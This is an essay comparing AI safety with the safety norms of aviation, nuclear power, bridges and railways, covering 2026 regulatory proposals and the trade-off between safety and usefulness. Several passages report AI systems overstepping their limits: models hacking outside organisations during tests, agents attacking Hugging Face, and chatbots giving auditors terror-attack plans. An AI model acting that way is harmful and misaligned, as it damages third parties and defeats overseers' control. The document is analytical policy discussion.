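# AI safety and the safety norms of other industries: whether safety and usefulness are opposed

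## What is being compared, and what "opposed" can mean

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. People who do, regulate or criticise this work often compare AI companies with the makers of aircraft, nuclear reactors, bridges and medicines. Those industries also make things that can kill many people at once, and much of what they make must meet safety rules before it can be used. Some writers cite them to argue that AI companies do too little, or that a safe product is simply a good product. Others cite them to argue that safety rules can hold back a useful technology for decades.

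### The companies, the harms and the year 2026

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Buhl, Sett and colleagues count only a handful of them in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024); OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Their models answer questions, write software and, when they work as agents, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. One possible harm is misuse, where a person uses a model to help commit a crime such as a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. In 2026, auditors from the US Government Accountability Office tested four widely used AI systems and got a viable plan for a terrorist attack from each in under twelve hours, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). The auditors said that the details were not new, but that the systems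 had saved weeks or months of work. Another harm is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system that pursues aims they did not give it. The main defence against loss of control is alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Agents can also cause damage by accident while carrying out a legitimate task. Buhl and colleagues use the term "catastrophic risk" for harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

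Researchers were comparing AI with aviation and nuclear power well before 2026, but that year the comparison entered lawmaking. In June Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called cars, airplanes and drugs the best analogy for AI at its present stage. He wanted rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, including a power to block the release of unsafe models. That summer AI agents attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate, citing a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and asking for binding standards. In October *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reported that a former safety lead at the company wanted model releases to follow the example of nuclear plants. In November a California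 panel recommended that state officials be able to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The federal government still had only an accord, based largely on voluntary measures, that six technology executives had signed with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that several bills were circulating ahead of the Democrats' return to control of Congress in January 2027, but that there was no agreement yet on what a final law would contain.

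### Three separate questions

People who compare AI with other industries on safety tend to mix up three questions: whether AI developers do less for safety than those industries, whether they should do as much, and whether doing as much would make AI products worse, more expensive or slower to release. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the other two.

Whether AI developers do less is a factual question. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) approaches it through the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In aerospace, according to the paper, a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions its makers took throughout development, and testing before release is one step among many. The safety cases that AI researchers have proposed mostly begin once the model exists, and they rely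 on tests that find nothing alarming. This comparison is based on a survey of research papers, so it is better evidence of how the field thinks about safety than of what any one company does internally.

A claim that AI developers do "less" also needs to specify which industry they are being compared with. Nancy Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) treats the differences between industries as a subject in its own right. Buhl and colleagues give the example of energy, petrochemicals and transport, where safety once meant following fixed design rules. The safety case emerged as an alternative after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s cast doubt on those rules. An AI company could fall short of one of these approaches while coming close to the other.

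Whether AI developers *should* do the same depends on further premises that writers often leave out. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, observes that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It concludes that the country should treat AI as it treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons. The conclusion follows only if the hazards are alike in the ways that matter and the older rules were well judged. Someone could accept every fact in the document and still reject either premise. There is also less agreement about the aim. Alan Tan, a professor of aviation law in Singapore, observes in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, while people agree on very little about how much priority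 safety should have in AI.

Whether making a technology safer makes it less useful is again an empirical question, but people often assume an answer. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, told The Straits Times that strong safety rules can help innovation because people adopt a new technology more readily when they trust it. Pollsters tend to assume the opposite, that safety rules slow innovation. Four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, according to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. That figure is good evidence that people would accept slower development to keep the rules, but it is no evidence that the rules would slow development.

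Making a product worse, making it more expensive and delaying it are also different drawbacks. Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first large stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Amodei announced in a post that appears in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Whether customers will find the model worse, or perhaps better, is a separate question.

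### Hazard, risk, safety, reliability and usefulness

The vocabulary comes mostly from safety engineering. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident if the conditions around the system are bad enough. A train going too fast to stop within the distance its driver can see is in a hazardous state even when the line ahead is clear.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Leveson's fuller definition combines how likely a hazard is to arise, how likely it is to lead to an accident, how long it lasts, and how severe the worst outcome would be. A regulator or company can set a risk threshold, a level of risk above which nobody may use the product. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI system, a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. They offer the number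 to illustrate the format and do not claim that anyone could yet show that a real model meets it.

Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an unplanned and *unacceptable* loss. Safety in this sense is freedom from unacceptable harm, a weaker condition than freedom from all risk. AI developers use the word in much the same way. Amodei wrote that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). People who agree on every measurement may therefore still disagree about whether a system is safe, because they find different losses acceptable.

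Reliability is the probability that a thing does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. A system can be reliable but unsafe, though the two properties are easy to confuse. In Leveson's example, a chemical plant can produce its chemicals day after day without a fault while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. More dependable pumps and valves would not help the neighbours, because nothing in the plant has failed.

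The reverse case occurred in the United States in November 2026, when the air traffic system stayed safe but became unreliable. Bad data had disrupted radar and radio links, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide. According to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, more than 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely over four hours, while the stoppage affected as many as 1.5 million passengers.

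Usefulness is what a technology does for its users, including its performance, price, availability and release date. The grounded passengers lost availability. In some systems, such as Leveson's examples of air traffic control and healthcare, safety is part of the purpose. In others, such as a chemical plant, safety is a constraint on how the operator may pursue a different goal, in this case making chemicals. Even where safety is part of the purpose, it can conflict with the system's other goals. Air traffic controllers can move more aircraft through the same sky by letting them fly closer together, but this reduces the safety margin.

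The chemical plant's toxic release is an externality, a harm to people who did not decide to run the risk. A filter on the chimney would greatly benefit the people who live next door, but its only effect on customers would be a higher price. So whether safety and usefulness are opposed can depend on whose safety and whose use one counts.

### The trade-off curve

Suppose an engineer plots every design that present knowledge allows, with safety on one axis and usefulness on the other. The best of these designs form a trade-off curve. A maker on the curve can gain safety only by giving up some usefulness, and vice versa. A maker below it, through carelessness or poor maintenance, can improve both without inventing anything. An invention moves the curve by making new designs possible.

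A train that must stop within the distance its driver can see makes this concrete. A train at speed *v* that brakes with a constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. If the driver can see a distance *d* ahead, the highest safe speed is the one at which the stopping distance equals *d*:

*v* = √(2*ad*)

If *d* is 1,000 m and the driver's reaction time is ignored, a brake that slows the train at 0.3 m/s² allows a top speed of √600, or 24.5 m/s (about 88 km/h). A brake that slows it at 0.9 m/s² allows √1,800, or 42.4 m/s (about 153 km/h). The table adds other choices the railway could make, with the time for a 300 km journey at constant speed as a rough measure of usefulness.

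| Brake | Speed | Stopping distance | Time for 300 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s² | 60 km/h | 463 m | 5 h |
| 0.3 m/s² | 88 km/h | 1,000 m | 3 h 24 min |
| 0.9 m/s² | 88 km/h | 333 m | 3 h 24 min |
| 0.9 m/s² | 120 km/h | 617 m | 2 h 30 min |
| 0.9 m/s² | 153 km/h | 1,000 m | 1 h 58 min |

With the old brake, a speed limit of 60 km/h adds 537 m of margin but makes the journey more than an hour and a half longer. Setting the limit only selects a point on the old curve. With the better brake, the railway can run at 120 km/h, which is both faster than the old train at its highest safe speed and quicker to stop. If the better brake costs more, fares may rise. Fares also count towards usefulness, so the table may slightly overstate the brake's benefit.

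The railway may also use the whole improvement to run trains faster. At 153 km/h the train again needs the full 1,000 m to stop, and a collision would involve three times the energy of one at 88 km/h. An invention that could make a system safer may leave the risk unchanged, or raise it, depending on how the operator uses it.

Other fields have safety improvements comparable to better brakes. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on the safety of complex systems, recommends removing hazards at the design stage, for instance by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, decoupling parts of a system, or fitting interlocks that block a dangerous action. Such changes sometimes leave the system almost as useful to its user, but they are not always available. Leveson gives the nuclear bomb as a hard case, because the most effective protections against accidental detonation also make it less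 likely to detonate when its owners want it to. Not building the bomb is safer still, and every trade-off curve ends at that option, where the system poses no hazard and has no use. For AI, the position of the curve is uncertain. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

The claim that safety and usefulness are "opposed" may therefore be about today's engineering or about all future engineering. The train example disproves the second claim as a general law but not the first, because a safer railway is a slower one until the better brake arrives. Someone who denies that the two are opposed could likewise mean either that present products lie below the curve, so that ordinary care would improve them with little effort, or that research will eventually move the curve. These beliefs lead to different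 policies. A regulator can demand ordinary care now if that is enough, but if safety needs an invention, somebody has to pay for the research, and people have to decide what to do until it succeeds. Under a rule that every train must be able to stop within 1,000 m, the railway can decide whether to run at 88 km/h now or wait for the better brake and run at 153 km/h.

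## The view that AI developers should meet the standards of other dangerous industries

An airline may not carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the manufacturer has shown a regulator that the design is safe enough, and a drug company may not sell a new medicine until it has done the same. In the United States, a frontier AI developer decides for itself when a new model is ready. People who want AI developers held to the same standard as these industries argue mainly that the burden of proof should fall on the developer.

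### The burden-of-proof argument

The argument has two premises. The first is that if a product can kill many people who never agreed to the risk, its maker must show that it is safe enough before anyone uses it. The second is that advanced AI is such a product. If both are true, developers must show that their models are safe enough, even if nobody has proved them dangerous.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a regulator sets a risk threshold, and tests can only place a model's true risk within a range. If the maker must prove safety, it may release the model only when the whole range is below the threshold. If the regulator must prove danger, it may block the model only when the whole range is above it. For example, suppose the threshold is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year, and the estimates run from one in ten million to one in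 ten thousand. The range includes the threshold, so the model stays off the market under the first rule and goes on sale under the second. The less anyone knows about a model, the wider the range, and the more often the burden of proof decides the outcome.

Much of the support for the premise that AI is dangerous comes from AI companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already seen in 2023 and 2024 that future AI might produce biological weapons capable of threatening millions of people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Both are forecasts, and he acknowledged that the attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the second, had hurt nobody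 and done minimal economic damage.

The incidents of 2026 are better evidence that the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three outside organisations. Google's Gemini broke into three outside companies during a test of its hacking skills, in one case by guessing passwords.

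Opponents who accept that AI is dangerous mostly deny the general rule, at least for a technology this young. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) described the key risks as poorly understood and speculative, and thought that research alone could easily take decades to produce a mature way of managing them. If he is right, no AI developer could yet give a regulator the kind of risk assessment that nuclear operators perform. Karnofsky preferred that companies adopt rough commitments early, such as adding a certain safeguard if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, and keep revising them, as they do with early versions of their products.

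Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has given a different reason for being lenient with developers. He told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI, as Michael Hiltzik reported in the L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*. People accept that trade with cars, but the argument is much less persuasive for a failure that could kill thousands of people who don't use the product.

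Someone who holds the rule can accept Karnofsky's facts and still disagree with him. If nobody can show that an aircraft is safe, it stays on the ground, even though passengers who wanted to fly lose out. The dispute is then about how much people would lose by waiting for AI, compared with what they might lose if a model turned out to be dangerous. They would lose less by waiting if the rule covered only the most capable models, because everyone could go on using the weaker ones.

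Karnofsky's doubts about the science can also support a stricter conclusion than his. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what dangers a model will pose. They infer that approving models one at a time would fail, and that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted in Common Dreams. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy aviation, because an approval is only as reliable as the test behind it. A bad test may be worse than no test if it makes people stop looking for dangers.

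### From licences to aircraft

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, makes one of the strictest versions of this argument. He wants developers to show before release that their systems will not cross certain lines, such as copying themselves without permission or helping terrorists make biological weapons. He thinks a company that doesn't know how to show this should keep its system off the market until it does.

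Altman asked for something close to this in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to take the licence away. Such a licence is in one way a stronger tool than product approval, because withdrawing it stops the developer from working on any model of that class, not just the one under review.

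Amodei came to support binding rules more slowly. He testified before the same subcommittee in July 2023, at a hearing on principles for regulating AI, but by his own account Anthropic then spent several years asking mainly for transparency laws, which would make companies disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. He feared that if lawmakers wrote detailed rules before the risks were clear, they would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived. The evidence he found most telling was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

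He wrote that his comparison with cars, aircraft and drugs might stop fitting the most powerful systems, perhaps quite soon. They might then look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity as a whole. Governments might need harsher measures at that point, but he did not want to adopt them early.

Amodei also criticized drug regulation later in the same essay. He complained that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European approval process, and asked for faster routes for medicines that AI helps to discover. This is consistent with his comparison between AI and drugs, because he thinks that drug regulators assume too much danger and that AI has too little regulation. He wants AI regulation to include the drug agencies' power to refuse approval, but with faster decisions.

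### How an aviation-style regulator would work

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework that the company published with the essay, gives the most detailed plan. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach that total. The developer would also have to earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, so small start-ups would be exempt.

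The developer would then test its model for four dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other dangers worse. It would publish a summary of the results, and an independent evaluator would publish a review. If a model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, the government could block its release or use fines to deter it. The fines would depend on the company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to reverse a release. Once the model was in use, the developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

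Amodei was not clear about who would bear the burden of proof. He wrote in one passage that the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which suggests that developers must show that their models meet them. In his list of proposals, however, the government may act if someone determines that a model presents unacceptable risks. Under this second wording, a model with inconclusive test results might still go on sale, whereas an aircraft with such results would not be certified.

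He also left open who would do the testing. A government agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration could do it, or the government could authorise private organisations to evaluate models against set standards and inspect their work. Amodei calls the second option "regulatory markets". Private evaluators might hire specialists more easily than an agency could, but a developer who can choose its evaluator has a reason to look for a lenient one, so the system would depend on how readily the government withdrew an evaluator's authorisation.

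### Inspectors from rival companies

David Victor, a professor of innovation and public policy at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a different arrangement in the L.A. Times in September 2026, modelled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. American nuclear companies founded the institute after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, when they realised that one careless operator could destroy public confidence in all of them. Experts from the companies inspect each other's plants. Victor, who sits on the institute's advisory board, credits it with making the industry both safer and more profitable.

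Victor proposes that a few large AI companies working in the United States set up a consortium, which would later admit members from other countries. Its inspectors would examine each company's practices and share what they learned about new risks. In the nuclear model, companies lend employees to inspect one another. Victor expects this part to transfer badly, because AI companies would be unwilling to lend key employees to inspect a rival or let a rival's employees see their trade secrets. He would instead have the consortium hire its own engineers and pay them enough to keep them.

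Victor separates two jobs that people usually call regulation. One is learning about risks, and the other is setting binding rules and punishing those who break them. Peer inspection is a way to learn about risks. It gives nobody the power to stop a release, so it does not meet the demand that makers prove safety first. It also depends on the threat of government regulation. Companies in other industries police themselves partly because they fear that the government will otherwise do it more harshly, and Victor thinks the American government may no longer be able to make that threat believable.

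### Evaluators inside the companies

Release tests and visiting inspectors can miss what happens while a company is building a model. The attack on Hugging Face took place during an internal evaluation, so a regulator who examined only finished products would have arrived too late. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

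Anthropic committed itself to this immediately. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that by the end of November the company had brought in evaluators from METR, which tests AI models, SecureBio, and the consulting firm Accenture. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on his Substack, thezvi, called the commitment excellent but thought it had not been fully carried out in practice. He found that companies, which have intellectual property to protect, were giving outsiders less access than an employee has.

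### The five principles of November 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, combined several of these ideas into an outline for legislation and extended them from the release of a model back to its training. A law would have five elements:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before they started to train it and before their own staff used it, as well as before release. They would report serious incidents publicly.
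2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test and audit each model. Regulators could block its training or internal use as well as its sale.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
5. The government would control the pace of progress, either by capping the computing power that companies spend on AI research or by blocking models whose abilities had outrun their safeguards.

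The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. Amodei compared it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea on a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait postponed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying on its own postponed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September of gaining "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock's estimate depends on one speculative forecast and assumes a fixed wait, whereas a regulator could extend the period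 under Amodei's proposal (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

The last principle comes closest to the original argument. Of its two versions, Amodei prefers the one that blocks models, because a developer could avoid a block by making its model safer, whereas a cap on computing power would slow careful and careless companies alike. If the law set the required safeguards in advance and made the developer show that it had them, the burden of proof would fall on the developer, as Russell wants. Johnson reports that Amodei would let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when to block a model.

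### The charge that companies are writing their own rules

Critics on the left and the right suspect AI companies' motives for welcoming regulation. Their concern is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Hiltzik accuses the AI industry of welcoming regulation only "as long as it's regulation it has designed". He recalls that in 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency tycoon, asked Congress to put his industry under the overstretched Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which would have spared it oversight by the better-funded and more sceptical Securities and Exchange Commission. *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), published by the conservative Patriot Post, likewise asked who stood to benefit most from Amodei's rules.

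Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of his September proposals would benefit Anthropic. Rivals would have to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf thinks embedded evaluators would fail without state backing, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. Pay is one reason, because evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company.

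Amodei has answered part of this with his November outline, which would make evaluators compulsory and let regulators block a model. That meets Karpf's demand for state power but doesn't answer his question about who pays. The outline would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, and a company that obeyed the rules could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness. A company that wanted only protection would be unlikely to ask for either. Amodei also wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

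Victor replies more generally that the industry employs most of the people who understand the technology, and that inspection by people who don't know what to look for "can be worse than nothing". This is a good reason to consult the companies, but a poor reason to let them decide how much risk the public should accept.

Hiltzik would begin with existing laws. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who points out that product liability and other longstanding laws already apply to AI companies. Those laws could punish a careless developer without any new agency. But courts usually award damages after the harm has happened. Hiltzik himself describes how a court effectively outlawed hydraulic gold mining in California in 1884, after miners had already devastated the Sacramento Valley. People who want proof of safety in advance are trying to prevent such harm before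 it happens.

The strongest evidence for the charge is a bill that Anthropic drafted and that Politico obtained in October. It would have allowed the government to block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, adds that the Commerce Department would have had to ask a judge, and that the danger had to be imminent. He gives the company some credit for proposing a test that a court could enforce, but notes that people who write their own test tend to write one they can pass. The draft also reversed the burden of proof that applies to aircraft makers, who have to convince the regulator before anyone flies. Under the bill, the government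 would have had to convince a court before it could stop a release.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were furious and that Anthropic had promised to revise the bill. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI said on social media that it was the only federal bill the company had ever supported, and that it did none of the sensible things in Amodei's November essay.

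None of this refutes the burden-of-proof argument, which Russell makes without a frontier AI company to protect. But it does give lawmakers a reason to set the standard of proof themselves. Amodei has promised to treat a law based on his five principles as one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills. To test this, he suggests that somebody write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

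## The view that a safe product and a useful product are the same thing

Stuart Russell thinks that an unsafe AI system is simply a bad one, and several technology executives who oppose a slowdown in AI development say much the same. Russell holds this view even though his call for proof of safety before release sounds like a demand to give up usefulness for safety.

People who hold this view may be making any of three claims. The first is that a dangerous product is by definition a bad product, as a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge. The second is a prediction that customers will stop using products they cannot trust. The third is a prediction that regulators, insurers and buyers will let a machine do more once its makers have shown that it is safe. Railways, airliners, nuclear reactors and ordinary workplaces provide evidence about the two predictions.

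### Bridges that don't fall down

Russell once remarked that civil engineers talk about building bridges, not about building bridges that don't fall down, because everybody takes it for granted that a bridge should stand. Similarly, he wanted AI researchers to treat making a system do what people want as part of building it. He added that this was a difficult, unsolved problem that the field had left off its research agenda.

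Pushmeet Kohli, who led robustness research at the AI laboratory DeepMind, agreed with the comparison when an interviewer put it to him (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*). He said that many people see safety work as a tax on the real work, but that he does not. He gave his own example, the seat belt. A driver going one kilometre will probably arrive safely without one, but among drivers who set out to circle the world, most of those who finish will have worn one.

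The risk of a serious crash grows with distance. At an invented rate of one in a million per kilometre, the risk is about 4% over 40,000 km, roughly the length of the equator. Putting on a seat belt takes the same few seconds whether the trip is one kilometre or 40,000. Kohli's argument is therefore strongest for systems that will run for a long time or make a great many decisions. It also relies on the driver being the person who gets hurt, because a seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians.

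Bridge engineers still have to decide how safe to make a bridge. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes one method, in which the designer simulates the bridge under load, looks up the strength of the steel, divides it by a safety factor such as 3, and checks that the force on every beam stays below the result. With a factor of 3, a bar under tension needs about three times as much steel as would just hold the calculated load. A factor of 6 doubles that amount, and travellers will notice no difference unless the load exceeds three times the estimate. Both bridges are good under Russell's definition, but the one built with a factor of 6 costs more.

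Engineers settled on such margins after many failures. A quarter of the iron truss railway bridges of the 1800s failed, according to the USENIX talk *Learning from other fields*, and engineers now design for three to six times the calculated load. The Tay Bridge in Scotland opened in June 1878 and carried passengers across the estuary as well as a sound bridge would have, until it fell in a storm in December 1879 with a train and 75 passengers on it. According to American Scientist, its engineer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a maximum wind force barely one-fifth of what it might have been that night. Even if he had tripled his estimate to be safe, he would have designed for only about three-fifths of that force.

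The comparison also supports a criticism of how companies release AI. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not "just build a bridge and let the public try it". *Why They're Worried* (2023), a survey of experts who signed that year's letter calling for a pause in AI development, quotes him and the roboticist Alan Winfield, who said that cautious engineering takes time. Both men share Russell's idea of good engineering, and Winfield accepts that it will delay the product.

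### What customers and gatekeepers will accept

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued in a post on 15 September 2026 that AI companies have a strong incentive to align their models because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*, described the post as a reply to Amodei's call for a slower pace. Zuckerberg added that any company that neglected alignment would fall behind, and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to improve safety and security, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*.

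Russell had made a similar prediction eleven years earlier. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he imagined a household robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and cooks the cat. He thought one or two such incidents would stop people from buying robots, and that makers therefore had a "huge economic incentive" to teach robots human values.

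Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher asked in 2019 to respond to Kohli's interview, worried more about failures that customers don't see than about visible ones like the cat. He agreed that making AI systems do what people want and making them more capable are closely linked, but he distinguished failures that would stop a product being useful or profitable from those most likely to damage civilisation in the long run. A system that misunderstands its instructions is hard to sell, but one that fully understands what people want and isn't trying to help them get it might sell very well for a time. Christiano concluded that people worried about the long run should choose problems that companies do not need to solve to make money (transcript in Bensinger, 2019, *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*).

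Zuckerberg's wording also doesn't cover harm to people other than the customer. An agent that helps its user break into a hospital's computers is doing what the user asked, so that customer has no reason to leave. Demand protects people best when the person who buys the product is also the person it would harm.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said on the day of Zuckerberg's post that having to choose between speed and safe products was "a false choice". In October he told Bloomberg that he would stop supplying chips to a customer building unsafe AI, though he thought current fears were excessive. The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* that he also argued that AI can monitor other AI, and that the industry should therefore develop AI faster. That is a reason to develop monitors faster, but speeding up all AI development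 would also bring forward the agents that need monitoring.

Huang's products fit the claim about permission better. KSAT's *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector* (2026) reports that he presented OpenShell in Berlin on 21 October. OpenShell is free software that watches an AI application from outside and blocks it if it breaks a company's policy. Railways had a device of this kind 150 years ago. A bank that can stop an agent with OpenShell has more reason to give the agent access to customers' accounts. If the software works, it could make agents more useful to the bank without making them more capable.

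### Railway brakes and couplers

In the 1870s, brakemen on American freight trains walked along the roofs of moving cars, sometimes in ice and darkness, and turned a wheel on each one to set its brake. To join two cars, a man stood between them as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. Many brakemen lost fingers or hands, and some died between the cars.

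George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869 and an automatic version three years later. In the automatic version, a pump on the locomotive keeps a pipe along the train full of compressed air, and each car carries its own tank. When the driver lets air out of the pipe, a valve on each car uses air from the tank to apply the brakes. If the train breaks in two, the pipe empties and both halves stop. Eli Janney's coupler, patented in 1873, locks by itself when two cars touch, so nobody has to stand between them to join them.

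Both inventions made trains more useful. A driver who could brake every car at once could stop in a shorter distance, and so could safely run faster. The new couplers were strong enough to pull heavier trains. The average American freight train carried about 175 tons in 1890 and 380 tons in 1910, according to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Bigger locomotives and steel cars account for much of the increase, but men setting brakes by hand from the roofs could hardly have controlled such heavy trains.

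Yet only a minority of freight cars had air brakes when Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893, more than twenty years after Westinghouse's patent. The act gave railways until 1898 to put automatic couplers on all cars and enough power brakes on each train for the driver to control it without brakemen. The commission later extended the deadline to August 1900. By that year nearly all freight cars had the couplers and most had the brakes.

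The owners had several reasons to resist devices that later proved profitable. Freight cars travelled over many companies' lines, and a car's air brake was useless if the car in front had no pipe to carry the air. Each railway therefore gained little until the others joined in, and the act solved this by giving them all the same deadline. Injuries also cost the owners little, because courts often held that a brakeman had accepted the ordinary dangers of his job. Passengers were paying customers who could sue more easily, and railways fitted air brakes to most passenger trains long before they fitted them to freight trains. Zuckerberg's prediction would have held for passenger cars but not for the freight cars where brakemen worked.

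The railway owners also had a good technical reason to wait. In trials at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886, the brakes on a fifty-car train took hold at the front well before the back, and the rear cars slammed into those ahead. Westinghouse fixed the fault in 1887 by redesigning the valve. If a law had required the brakes in 1880, railways would have had to buy equipment that did not yet work on long freight trains.

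Coupling accidents killed more than 400 railway workers and injured more than 11,000 in the year to June 1893, by the commission's count. By 1902, deaths had fallen by more than half and injuries by about three-quarters, although the railways employed many more people.

### Drivers, seat belts and speed

The death rate among all railway employees fell much less. The commission's figures work out to about 3.1 deaths per thousand employees in 1893, 2.5 in 1902 and 2.7 in 1907. The railways were running heavier trains on busier lines, so they may have used some of the added safety to move more freight. Economists call this risk compensation. People who feel better protected take more risk, which cancels some or all of the protection.

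The best-known evidence concerns Kohli's own example. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman studied American rules requiring carmakers to fit seat belts and other protection. He found that occupants became less likely to die in a crash, but more crashes and more pedestrian deaths offset the gain. If he was right, the belt helped drivers finish their journeys but put other people at greater risk.

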